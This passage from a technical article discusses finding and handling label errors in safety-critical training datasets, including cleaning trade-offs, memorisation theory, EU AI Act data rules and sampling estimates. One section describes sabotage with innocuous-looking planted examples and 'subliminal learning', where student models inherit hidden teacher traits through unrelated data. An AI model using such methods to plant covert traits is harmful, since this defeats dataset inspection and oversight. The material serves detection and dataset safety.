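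A more general test is to train a model to recognise which dataset or hospital an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, did this with public chest X-ray collections and reached near-perfect accuracy. This shows that the images contain information that identifies their source, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. Diagnostic models trained on one collection did substantially worse on the others, which is more direct evidence that they do use it, although differences between the patients and the labelling methods could explain some of the drop.

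If nobody suspects the cue, the developer has to look for groups in which the model fails. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises separate tests for relevant subsets, such as patient groups and scanners, but warns that choosing them takes extensive knowledge of the task. Hospital records often lack the details needed to define these subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical models sometimes fail in groups that don't match the information developers have, such as age and sex.

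Clustering can sometimes find harmful examples that the checks miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the classifier's internal features and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference a radiologist would probably notice. The same method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

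### Situations that nobody collected

A check that scores existing examples cannot flag missing ones, such as photographs of wheelchair users at night that were never taken. A detector may still find an unlabelled pedestrian, because the picture is in the dataset.

Collecting more data in the same way may not help. Suppose one in 100,000 of the crops a car encounters shows a wheelchair user at night. A random collection of 100,000 crops has a 37% chance of containing none. If the recording cars drove only in daylight, the collection will contain none, however large it is.

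Having only a few examples of a situation is also harmful. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 75% of the dolphin images from CIFAR-100's training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broader class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. There was nothing wrong with the remaining dolphin images or their labels.

Coverage analysis lists the situations the system should handle and counts the examples of each. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, propose doing this with an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain and their properties. They built one for emergency road vehicles, which self-driving cars must recognise, and planned a second for image quality. A dataset passes if it has enough examples of every variation in the ontologies.

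The number of situations grows quickly when properties are combined. Six kinds of road user, four kinds of weather, three light levels and three degrees of concealment make 216 combinations. A dataset of 100,000 crops would average 463 per combination, but could still have none of a half-hidden wheelchair user in snow at night. Counting each property separately would miss this gap, because the dataset may have many snow scenes, many night scenes and some wheelchair users.

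Any such list also reflects what the people who wrote it thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues make this point about lists of disease subtypes, and add that new treatments and previously unseen diseases can make a list out of date. Independent data, especially from the places where the system will operate, can reveal what is missing from the list. RVL-CDIP, for example, has no documents from after 2006 and almost none that began as digital files. On newer documents of the same 16 types from other sources, image-only models trained on RVL-CDIP lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while models that used the text lost only 3 to 4.

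Vonderhaar and colleagues note that a model can be confident and wrong about something its training data never covered. Low confidence during operation therefore doesn't reliably reveal gaps in the training data.

### Mistakes that the inspection model shares

Many developers inspect a dataset with a model that someone else trained on other data. Such a model hasn't learned the dataset's wrong labels, so it can expose a systematic error that a trial model would copy, but only if it doesn't make the same error itself.

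Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 pedestrian crops have the wrong label, and the pretrained model misclassifies 5% of all crops. If its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', it misclassifies only about 250 of the 5,000, and some of those predictions will still differ from the recorded label. But if the same images are hard for both people and the model, the model might repeat the annotators' exact mistake on 2,000 of the 5,000. A check that compares predictions with labels would then miss all 2,000, even though the model is still 95% accurate. Testing the model against the dataset's labels would not reveal the overlap, because each shared mistake would count as correct.

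CLIP's features appear to place close together some of the classes that people confuse. Lim and colleagues used these features to map CIFAR-10N's images. Where human errors formed clusters on the map, the wrong label was usually the name of the nearest other class.

Data from another source can be less independent than it seems. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are large collections of chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford, but the same software labelled both by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that found no sign of pneumonia, but the software labelled it "pneumonia", apparently because it contained the word. If a developer uses a model trained on CheXpert's labels to inspect MIMIC-CXR, the model could repeat such errors. But the model isn't given the reports, so it can learn a labelling error only if the affected X-rays have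 something visible in common.

The overlap may also be in the images rather than the labels. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers on document classification and found that 22 used models pretrained on the archive that RVL-CDIP came from, or on data derived from it. The pretraining data had the same stamps and the same gaps in coverage, so these models would be a poor choice for finding either. This doesn't prove that the models had learned RVL-CDIP's wrong labels.

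A similar problem arises in content filters when language models supply the training labels, as they did for LionGuard. If all three of its labelling models mislabelled posts containing a local slur, a fourth model trained on similar text might well make the same mistake. Agreement between several models is strong evidence that a label is right only if their errors are largely independent.

A developer can spot signs of this in provenance records that list the pretraining data, labelling software and base model behind each label. To measure the overlap, the developer needs labels from an independent source. Specialists could label a random sample without seeing the existing labels or the model's suggestions, or the developer could use a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test for pneumonia or a second sensor to detect pedestrians.

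### Harm that no single example contains

Some examples can also be harmful only in combination. Someone sabotaging a classifier can plant examples that are correctly labelled and statistically ordinary, so inspecting them one at a time may reveal nothing. Provenance records can show who supplied or changed each part of the dataset, and tests on independent data may reveal the effect on the trained model if they include the conditions in which the harm appears.

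In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect that requires no attacker, which they called subliminal learning. It can occur when a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers often train models this way to get a smaller or cheaper version of a good one.

The clearest demonstration uses handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it as follows:

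1. They created two identical small networks with the same random starting parameters. Each had 13 outputs: one for each of the ten digits and three with no assigned meaning.
2. They trained the teacher to classify MNIST digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. They showed both networks images of random noise and trained the student to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs.
4. They tested the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

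The student classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average over 100 repetitions, with results from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. The student had learned this without seeing any digits, digit labels or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

The explanation lies in the parameters that all 13 outputs share. Learning digits changes the teacher's inner layers, which also changes its three meaningless outputs. The student starts from the same parameters, so matching those three outputs tends to move its inner layers in a similar direction. For a small training step, the effect on the student's digit loss is roughly

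change in digit loss = −step size × (g_digit · g_copy)

Here g_digit and g_copy are the gradients of the loss on digits and the loss for copying the three outputs. If their dot product is positive, learning to copy also improves digit recognition. Kitkana and Arora found a positive dot product in 78% of the steps, though the gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each copying step that reduced the loss on digits, the student copied the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

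Inspecting the data would reveal only noise images, each paired with three numbers. The numbers are exactly what the teacher produced, so there are no label errors, and none of the images stands out. Nothing in the dataset refers to digits. The theory predicts the transfer only for a student that starts close to the teacher, so the effect also depends on which network is trained on the data.

The 2025 experiments found a similar effect in language models. For example, a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers sometimes inherited the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). The teacher and student had to share a base model, the pretrained model from which both were made (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). According to *Subliminal Learning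 is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal, so it did not lie in the general meaning of the text.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. LoRA can't explain the digit result, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced by training all of a network's parameters.

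A developer of a safety-critical classifier could encounter this effect when using a teacher's outputs as training labels. For example, if the teacher had learned to rely on a hospital's marker, a student with the same base model might learn to rely on it too, even from images without markers. None of the experiments described here has shown this, but the digit result makes it plausible. Provenance records can show whether the teacher and student share a base model, provided they name the teacher and both base models. If the base models are unrelated, the student is unlikely to acquire the reliance this way.

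If the teacher and student are related, the developer should test both for unwanted habits. Kitkana and Arora tried a countermeasure that had worked on small language models, keeping the student's outputs close to their original values early in training, but the student still reached 49% accuracy on digits. Hidden traits may be detectable from the data, however. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovered a teacher's hidden trait from the training data by optimising a prompt. This method uses a model to interpret the dataset as a whole instead of scoring its examples one by one.

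## Should flagged examples be removed, relabelled or kept?

The man in the wheelchair and the crossing woman labelled "no person" can look equally suspicious, whether a check uses a model's predictions or the labels of neighbouring crops. Deleting the woman's crop would do little harm because the dataset has thousands of pictures of people crossing on foot, but deleting the man's may remove the only crop of its kind. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes this problem for self-influence, which is high for both mislabelled examples and useful rare ones.

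A developer can delete flagged examples automatically, relabel them automatically with the class the model suggests, ask people to review them, or keep them with a soft label or a lower weight in training. The best choice depends on how valuable a rare example is and how much harm a wrong label does.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offered an explanation of why networks that memorise their training labels still classify new inputs well. It concerns data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a large share. The argument runs as follows:

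1. Each class contains many kinds of input, a few of them common and most of them rare.
2. A model often cannot classify a kind of input reliably until it has trained on at least one example of it.
3. In a dataset of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once. If the other examples give no clue to the label of such an example, the model can fit it only by memorising it.
4. If that kind makes up about 1/n of future inputs, memorising the example lowers the error rate by up to about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, memorising it brings almost no benefit.
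5. A single example does not reveal how common its kind is. To get close to the lowest possible error rate, a model therefore has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones.

In its simplest form, the result is

extra error ≥ τ × number of once-only examples that the model fails to fit

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind of input, given that it appeared exactly once in the dataset. Suppose there are 100 kinds of road user that each make up 1 in 100,000 crops, and 10,000 kinds that each make up 1 in 10 million. In a dataset of 100,000 crops, about 37 kinds from the more frequent group and 99 from the rarer group will appear exactly once. A kind that appears once therefore has about a 27% chance of belonging to the more frequent group, and τ is about 2.8 in a million.

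Failing to fit rare examples raises the error rate more when they make up a larger share of the data. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the dataset. With ten classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that fits none of these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

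The argument also covers some wrong labels. When an example is the only one of its kind, its recorded label may be the best available evidence, so memorising it helps on average as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. But thousands of similar crops show what the crossing woman's label should be, and Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label in such a case is unnecessary and can be harmful.

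### Measuring what memorised examples are worth

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images. They used the memorisation score described earlier, which measures how much more often a network predicts an example's label after training on that example. To estimate it, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. This avoided leaving out each image in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

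A cross-validated check tends to flag images with high scores, so deleting everything it flags means deleting many memorised examples.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Although these images included outliers and wrong labels, removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

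Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The training images in these pairs make up at most 2% of the training set. Removing them lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Of these 888 images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image.

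Some of this benefit would not carry over to a deployed system. Where a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. However, more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different series.

### What follows for rare hazards

These results are a good reason not to delete a lone example of a wheelchair user without looking at it. The case is stronger when a mistake could injure someone, because the theory counts every mistake equally. Under the theory, a kind of input that makes up 1 in 10 million crops is hardly worth learning when the training set has 100,000 examples. But a fleet of 1,000 cars, each classifying ten crops a second, would encounter such a crop about every 17 minutes.

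The results don't show that every flagged example should be kept. On ImageNet, the memorised images contributed only about 1.3 times as much to accuracy as random ones, and Feldman and Zhang found clearly mislabelled images among those with the highest scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when they are common, and that it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions fit typical datasets.

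Keeping one example of a hazard also does not replace collecting more. Even when the matching training images were kept, the networks misclassified 28% of the 888 test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, step 4 of Feldman's argument does not apply to a hazard with no examples.

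A developer also cannot easily calculate which flagged examples are worth keeping. The calculation takes thousands of training runs, and it can identify a training image as useful only if the test set contains something similar. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that retrained only the last layer of the network. It found 38 strongly memorised images in CIFAR-100, while the full method found 18,099.

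A person can often tell at a glance whether to remove, relabel or keep a flagged example. According to the theory, an algorithm cannot tell a useful example from a useless one from the dataset alone. A reviewer also has knowledge from outside the dataset, such as what a wheelchair is and where the car will drive.

### Four ways to treat a flagged example

In the earlier dataset of 100,000 crops with 5,000 label errors, a check flags 5,000 crops, of which 3,750 are mislabelled and 1,250 are correctly labelled.

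**Automatic deletion** leaves 95,000 crops with 1,250 errors, an error rate of 1.3%. It also removes the 1,250 flagged crops that were correctly labelled, which are likely to include a disproportionate number of rare and difficult ones.

**Automatic relabelling** keeps every crop, but gives the 1,250 correctly labelled flagged crops a wrong label. Even if the model suggests the right class for every flagged error, the dataset ends up with 2,500 errors, or 2.5%. Relabelling reduces the number of errors only if precision is above 50%, and the required precision is higher if some suggestions are wrong. It can also create a systematic error: if the trial model classifies wheelchair users as cyclists, it will relabel correctly labelled wheelchair users as cyclists.

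Human review can correct labelling errors and keep rare cases, but it takes time and introduces some new mistakes. Reviewers who see the model's suggestion may also accept it too readily.

**Keeping the example with a soft label or lower weight** avoids an irreversible decision. A soft label suits the teenager with the bicycle if it comes from several annotators. Mixing the recorded label with the model's prediction is riskier. Suppose the man in the wheelchair is labelled "pedestrian", but the model gives probabilities of 0.1 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "cyclist". An even mix gives 0.55 and 0.45, which trains the classifier to give near-even probabilities in a clear case.

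A lower weight reduces the harm from a wrong label and the benefit from a rare correct one by the same factor. At a weight of 0.2, the lone wheelchair user counts a fifth as much as a full-weight example. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation will hurt under-represented groups most, and lower weights could have that effect. The three studies of final accuracy described next all tested deletion, so they don't show whether weighting or relabelling works better.

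### Accuracy after deletion

Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, planted label errors between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, then deleted every flagged image and retrained the network. One of the checks used to flag images was a version of confident learning. A stricter variant averaged five predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, and counted a label as wrong only if entropy was low. The table shows test accuracy.

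| Dataset | Planted errors | Correct images deleted per error, confident learning | No deletion | Confident learning | Stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2.0 | 89.2% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.1 | 76.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 6.1 | 69.6% | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 1.6 | 58.6% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 6.7 | 59.8% | 56.4% | 57.7% |
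| Tiny-ImageNet | 20% | 1.5 | 60.2% | 54.0% | 55.9% |

Deletion helped most in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). When 5% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were wrong, confident learning deleted about 13,600 correctly labelled images along with about 2,240 mislabelled ones, and accuracy fell. Automatic relabelling would have given those 13,600 images wrong labels.

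On Tiny-ImageNet, deleting the flagged examples reduced accuracy at every error rate, whichever check flagged them. This contradicts the paper's broad conclusion that selectively cleaned data beat larger, noisier data. But accuracy without deletion did not fall as the planted errors increased from 5% to 20%, which is surprising and makes this result hard to interpret. Errors were planted only in the training data, and the standard test sets were not cleaned for the experiment. Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed hundreds of wrong labels in the CIFAR-100 test set.

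Chaudhry and colleagues report a much larger benefit from their feature-based check. They mislabelled a random 10% of the training and validation images in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, and fine-tuned a pretrained network on the data before and after cleaning. Over 50 trials, their method cut the number of test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning and 13.5% for a feature-based version of confident learning. The experiment removed the flagged images rather than correcting their labels, although the paper's abstract refers to "corrected data". No errors were planted in the test set, but its original labels may still contain mistakes.

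This is also a favourable case. In a separate test with 5% planted errors, using the same kind of network and the same dataset, the method found 80% of the errors with a precision of 79%. On RetinaMNIST, a set of retina photographs, it found only 36% with a precision of 33%, so automatic deletion would have removed about two correctly labelled images for every error.

Srikanth and colleagues provide the best evidence on real label errors, because experts had agreed on the labels of both their test sets. Their datasets were CheXpert, which has software-generated training labels, and METER-ML, a collection of aerial and satellite images of facilities that emit methane. They used SEMD to find examples with suspicious labels, deleted those examples and retrained a simple classifier on pretrained features.

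An image in these datasets can have several labels, and deleting whole images worked poorly. Deleting only the suspicious labels worked better, as did choosing the deletion method and amount separately for each class. However, those choices relied on a validation set with expert labels, which many developers lack.

The benefit of deleting labels was largest with roughly 4,000 to 20,000 training images and shrank as the datasets grew. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data are less sensitive to wrong labels, and that some of the deleted labels were correct or still useful. They also note that cleaning did not make up for the lack of perfect labels.

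### Rare classes and demographic groups

Deleting flagged examples helped some classes and harmed others. When the researchers used 5% of CheXpert, deletion raised AUROC by 3.3 percentage points for an enlarged heart and 3.0 for partial collapse of a lung, but lowered it by 0.5 for fluid in the lungs. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, deletion raised AUROC by 0.3 points with 5% of the data but seemed to lower it with a quarter, half or all of the data. With 5% of METER-ML, deletion raised AUROC by 6.1 points for landfills but did not raise it for wastewater plants.

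These results are for whole classes, and losses for some groups within a class could be larger. In one case, removing ambiguous pedestrian examples from the training data made a detector miss more people who were partly hidden.

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, examined demographic groups in five sets of census, financial and health records. They used confident learning to flag labels, switched every flagged label to the other class and retrained three types of classifier. Counting their tests on missing values and outlying numbers, they evaluated 26,400 models. They compared groups on two measures:

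- **Equal opportunity** requires the classifier to find the same share of true positive cases in each group. In a medical test, this would be the share of sick patients it detects.
- **Predictive parity** requires the same share of positive predictions to be correct in each group. In the medical test, this would be the share of alarms that are real.

Switching the flagged labels improved accuracy in most cases. It was very likely to bring groups closer to equal opportunity, but also to move them further from predictive parity. Both effects were stronger for groups defined by more than one attribute, such as older men compared with younger women. A developer who measured only one of these fairness criteria could call the same cleaning step fair or unfair, depending on which one they used.

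The test labels limit what these results can show. Nobody knew the true labels, and the researchers left the test labels unchanged, so any bias in the original labels also affects the scores.

In most of the comparisons, confident learning flagged a larger share of the privileged group's labels. Guha and colleagues suggest that current methods may find only the kinds of error that affect the majority, though they could not test this without true labels. If they are right, automatic cleaning would leave errors in a minority's labels uncorrected.

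Replacing outlying numbers with a typical value, such as the column's average, was very likely to reduce accuracy. When the replacement affected fairness, it was more likely to reduce it than improve it.

Some cleaning methods account for fairness. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) chooses which labels to change partly by how much each change would increase demographic parity, the similarity between groups in how often they receive a favourable label. On average, models trained on the corrected data scored 150% higher on this measure than models trained on the noisy labels. This approach may suit lending decisions in which past discrimination shaped the labels, but it suits a medical classifier less well if a disease is more common in one group, because equalising the rates could mean changing correct labels.

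### When wrong labels cost more than lost examples

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that missing an error often does more harm than deleting a correct example, especially in a large dataset with many similar examples. Wrong labels can also harm small groups. Some methods try to help these groups by retraining a model on the examples it misclassified, because many of those come from small groups. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that as label errors increased, mislabelled majority examples outnumbered minority examples among those misclassified, and accuracy for the worst-served group dropped sharply. *GFLC* (2025) cites evidence that label errors can make some methods designed for fairness more biased than ordinary ones.

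Both sides can be right, depending on the dataset. As a rough guide, automatic deletion pays if

precision × harm of a wrong label > (1 − precision) × value of a correct example

Deleting flagged examples is worthwhile at the 79% precision measured on PneumoniaMNIST unless losing a correct example does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as leaving an error in. At confident learning's 13% precision on Tiny-ImageNet, deletion is worthwhile only if leaving an error in does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as losing a correct example.

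Deleting flagged examples is most reasonable when errors are common and scattered, the check is precise, and many similar examples remain after each deletion. Keeping or reviewing them makes more sense when precision is low, when each kind of input has few examples, or when the dataset is large enough for the network to tolerate the errors. Correct examples of a rare hazard can be so valuable that no check is realistically precise enough to justify deleting flagged ones without review.

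### A decision procedure

1. **Separate the rare and hazardous cases.** List the rare classes and dangerous situations before looking at the scores. Send a flagged example to human review if its recorded label, the model's suggested class or its source record points to one of them, or if it has few close neighbours. In the pedestrian dataset, this includes every flagged crop that either the label or the model identifies as a person.
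2. **Ask whether the deployed system could meet this input.** If it couldn't, as with the parking receipt, remove the example and find out how it got in. If the reviewer isn't sure, keep it.
3. **Check the label against the guidelines.** If the label is right, keep the example at full weight, and collect more like it if it is rare. If the label is wrong, correct it and look for the same mistake in similar examples. If competent annotators disagree, clarify the guideline or use a soft label based on their answers.
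4. **Sample the remaining flagged examples.** These should come from common, low-risk kinds of input. Have people check 200 at random. If 150 are errors, precision is about 75%, give or take 6 percentage points, and automatic deletion is reasonable if plenty of similar examples remain. If precision is low, keep the examples or review them individually.
5. **Retrain and compare.** Measure accuracy before and after the changes for each rare class and hazardous situation, using test labels that people have checked. Keep a copy of everything deleted, and restore the relevant examples for review if accuracy falls in any of these groups.

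## How can a developer show how many errors remain?

Once reviewers have dealt with the flagged examples, the developer knows how many errors they corrected but not how many remain. Anyone assessing the finished system's safety will want to know, and EU law will soon impose data quality requirements for some products.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many whose failure could injure someone. The 2021 draft required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", as Geerkens and colleagues quoted it in their paper on QI². No large dataset could have met that standard literally. The adopted Article 10(3), on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose, but complete and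 free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary at the top of that page omits the qualification and calls for data that are free of errors, but it is not legally binding.

The requirement also covers labels, which recital 67 of the Act mentions explicitly (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Article 10(2) also requires suitable practices for annotating, labelling and cleaning data, and for identifying its shortcomings. But Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and no method for measuring one. The meaning of "the best extent possible" will probably depend on what a developer could reasonably have done, so developers would be wise to record which checks they ran, what those checks are likely to have missed and why further review was impractical.

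As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

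The data requirements in Article 10 don't apply directly to the pedestrian classifier. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists motor vehicles, railways and civil aviation in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the Act apply directly to Section B products. The data requirements can still apply through the laws for each sector. For example, new EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

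### What the technical standards add

A draft European standard on datasets may eventually supply the missing detail. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* (prEN 18284) defines metrics and methods for assessing dataset qualities such as completeness and correctness. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who leads the working group responsible for the standard, outlined a version with a separate clause on annotations. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from Luxembourg that includes standards published in 2026, does not show it as published.

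ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning, has been available since 2024. Part 2 specifies data quality measures and gives guidance on reporting them (CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*, 2024), and Part 4 covers how to organise the labelling of training data (CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2024). Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality but does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics (CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024), so following it doesn't show that a dataset has few errors.

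For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for datasets around ISO/PAS 8800. The framework covers the annotation, collection, curation and maintenance of data, and includes an analysis of the hazards that a deficient dataset could cause. All five authors work at the chip maker Qualcomm.

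Earlier safety standards gave developers little help. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on machine learning models for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing such models. One engineer said that ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics, specifies how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable, but for software "doesn't give any failure rates or anything like that". A developer looking for an acceptable share of wrong labels would likewise find no figure in the standard.

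### A safety argument for a driverless train

Without a fixed limit, a developer has to argue that the labels are good enough. This argument can form part of a safety assurance case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for its intended use. AMLAS, an assurance method from the University of York, helps developers work out what evidence they need at each stage of building a model. Schnitzer and colleagues consider AMLAS too generic because it doesn't start from the known weaknesses of AI. Their method starts with a list of these weaknesses, including "inaccurate data labels".

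They applied it to a model that marks the track in images from a driverless regional train. They split the problem of inaccurate labels into three goals and five requirements, each of which a project either meets or fails:

| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A labelling process that produces accurate labels | The process follows established quality guidelines |
| | Annotators take a test on the labelling guidelines |
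| Evidence of how accurate the labels are and how errors affect the model | A human inspector reviews more than x% of the labels |
| | Training on inaccurate labels changes the model's performance by no more than ε |
| Automatic detection of inaccurate labels | Every image that scores below v on a measure based on confident learning is either excluded or revised by a person |

Schnitzer and colleagues leave x, ε and v for each project to set. Clear pass marks make the argument easy to audit, but a project could pass with many wrong labels. To show that it has met the human-review requirement, it needs only a report that people have checked x% of the labels. Suppose x is 9 and inspectors check a random 10,000 of 100,000 labels, correcting 500. The project passes, although at the same error rate about 4,500 errors would remain among the unchecked labels. The last requirement is even easier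 to meet, because a project could set v so low that no image falls below it and none needs revising.

Checking the requirement on performance takes an experiment in which the developer trains one model on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones, then compares them on a test set with accurate labels. Both models need the same architecture and training setup as the model that will run on the train. The experiment can show that the model tolerates a given number of errors of a given kind, but this is useful only if the developer knows roughly how many such errors the real dataset contains. Even if the two models differ little on average, the one trained on altered labels could perform much worse on rare inputs.

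Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the procedures behind ImageNet and COCO as possible models for the labelling guidelines. Both datasets contain many errors, so following their procedures would be weak evidence of accurate labels. The researchers don't claim that their example requirements are sufficient, and they recommend that experts in safety, AI and the field of application judge the evidence together.

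Geerkens and colleagues propose linking the amount of label review to the safety integrity level, a grade for how reliably a safety function must work. Under their example rule, people would check the label of every example that QI² flags as a potential outlier, meaning that its label looks unexpected given its 10 to 50 nearest neighbours. A more critical system could require a different range of neighbourhood sizes. They expect these checks to remove many wrong labels at relatively low cost, but did not measure the effect.

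The rule usefully requires more work where mistakes are more dangerous. But it sets how many suspicious labels people check, so a project could follow it fully even if QI² misses most of the errors. A project could instead tie the integrity level to a maximum remaining error rate, provided it can measure that rate.

### Planted errors and flagged examples

A developer can test a check by planting errors. They change some labels that people have confirmed as correct, run the check and count how many of the changed labels it flags. If they plant 500 random errors in the pedestrian dataset and the check flags 460, it has missed 40, a false negative rate of 8%.

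The same check also finds 3,750 real errors. If it had missed 8% of the real ones too, the dataset would have contained about 4,080 (3,750 / 0.92), and only about 330 would remain, but in the running example 1,250 actually remain. Annotators' mistakes are often harder to find than random ones, so the planted errors make the check look better than it is. In Penquitt and colleagues' comparison on driving images and everyday photographs, methods that had performed well on artificial errors struggled with real ones.

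Planted errors are more informative when the developer is worried about a particular error. For example, the developer could label every wheelchair user "cyclist" in a copy of the dataset and run the check on the copy. If the check flags almost none of the changed labels, it would probably miss the same systematic error in the real labels. A short list of flags on the real dataset would then be no evidence that the error is absent, though the test doesn't show whether it is present.

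Reviewing the flagged examples measures the precision of the check but not how many errors it missed. If 3,750 of 5,000 flagged crops are mislabelled, precision is 75% whether the other 95,000 crops contain 100 errors or 10,000. The false negative rate would be about 3% in the first case and 73% in the second.

### Sampling the unflagged examples

To estimate how many errors a check missed, people have to review a random sample of the examples it did not flag. Suppose they review 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged crops and find 13 wrong labels, or 1.3%, which suggests about 1,240 errors in all 95,000. Because the sample contains so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.8% to 2.2%, or roughly 720 to 2,100 errors. Combined with the 3,750 errors found, that range puts the false negative rate between 16% and 36%.

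The developer also needs to sample the 5,000 crops that people have already reviewed, because reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. If 10 of 250 sampled crops still have the wrong label, about 200 of the 5,000 do. This brings the estimate for the whole dataset to about 1,440 errors, or 1.4%.

The 13 errors are also worth studying individually, because a random sample gives a fair picture of what the check overlooks, unlike the flagged errors, which show only what it is good at finding. If most of the 13 involve distant people at dusk, the developer can look for more errors among similar images.

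Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance is 5% when pn is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. A clean sample therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about

p ≤ 3 / n

To get a bound of 0.1%, the developer needs a sample of about 3,000 labels with no errors. If 0.1% or more of the labels were wrong, a sample this large would have no errors at most 5% of the time. The probability that the error rate is below 0.1% also depends on how likely a low rate was before anyone looked, so it may not be 95%.

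The calculation hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so a sample of 3,000 labels is enough for 95,000 crops or 95 million. But an error rate of 0.1% means 95 wrong labels in the smaller dataset and 95,000 in the larger one.

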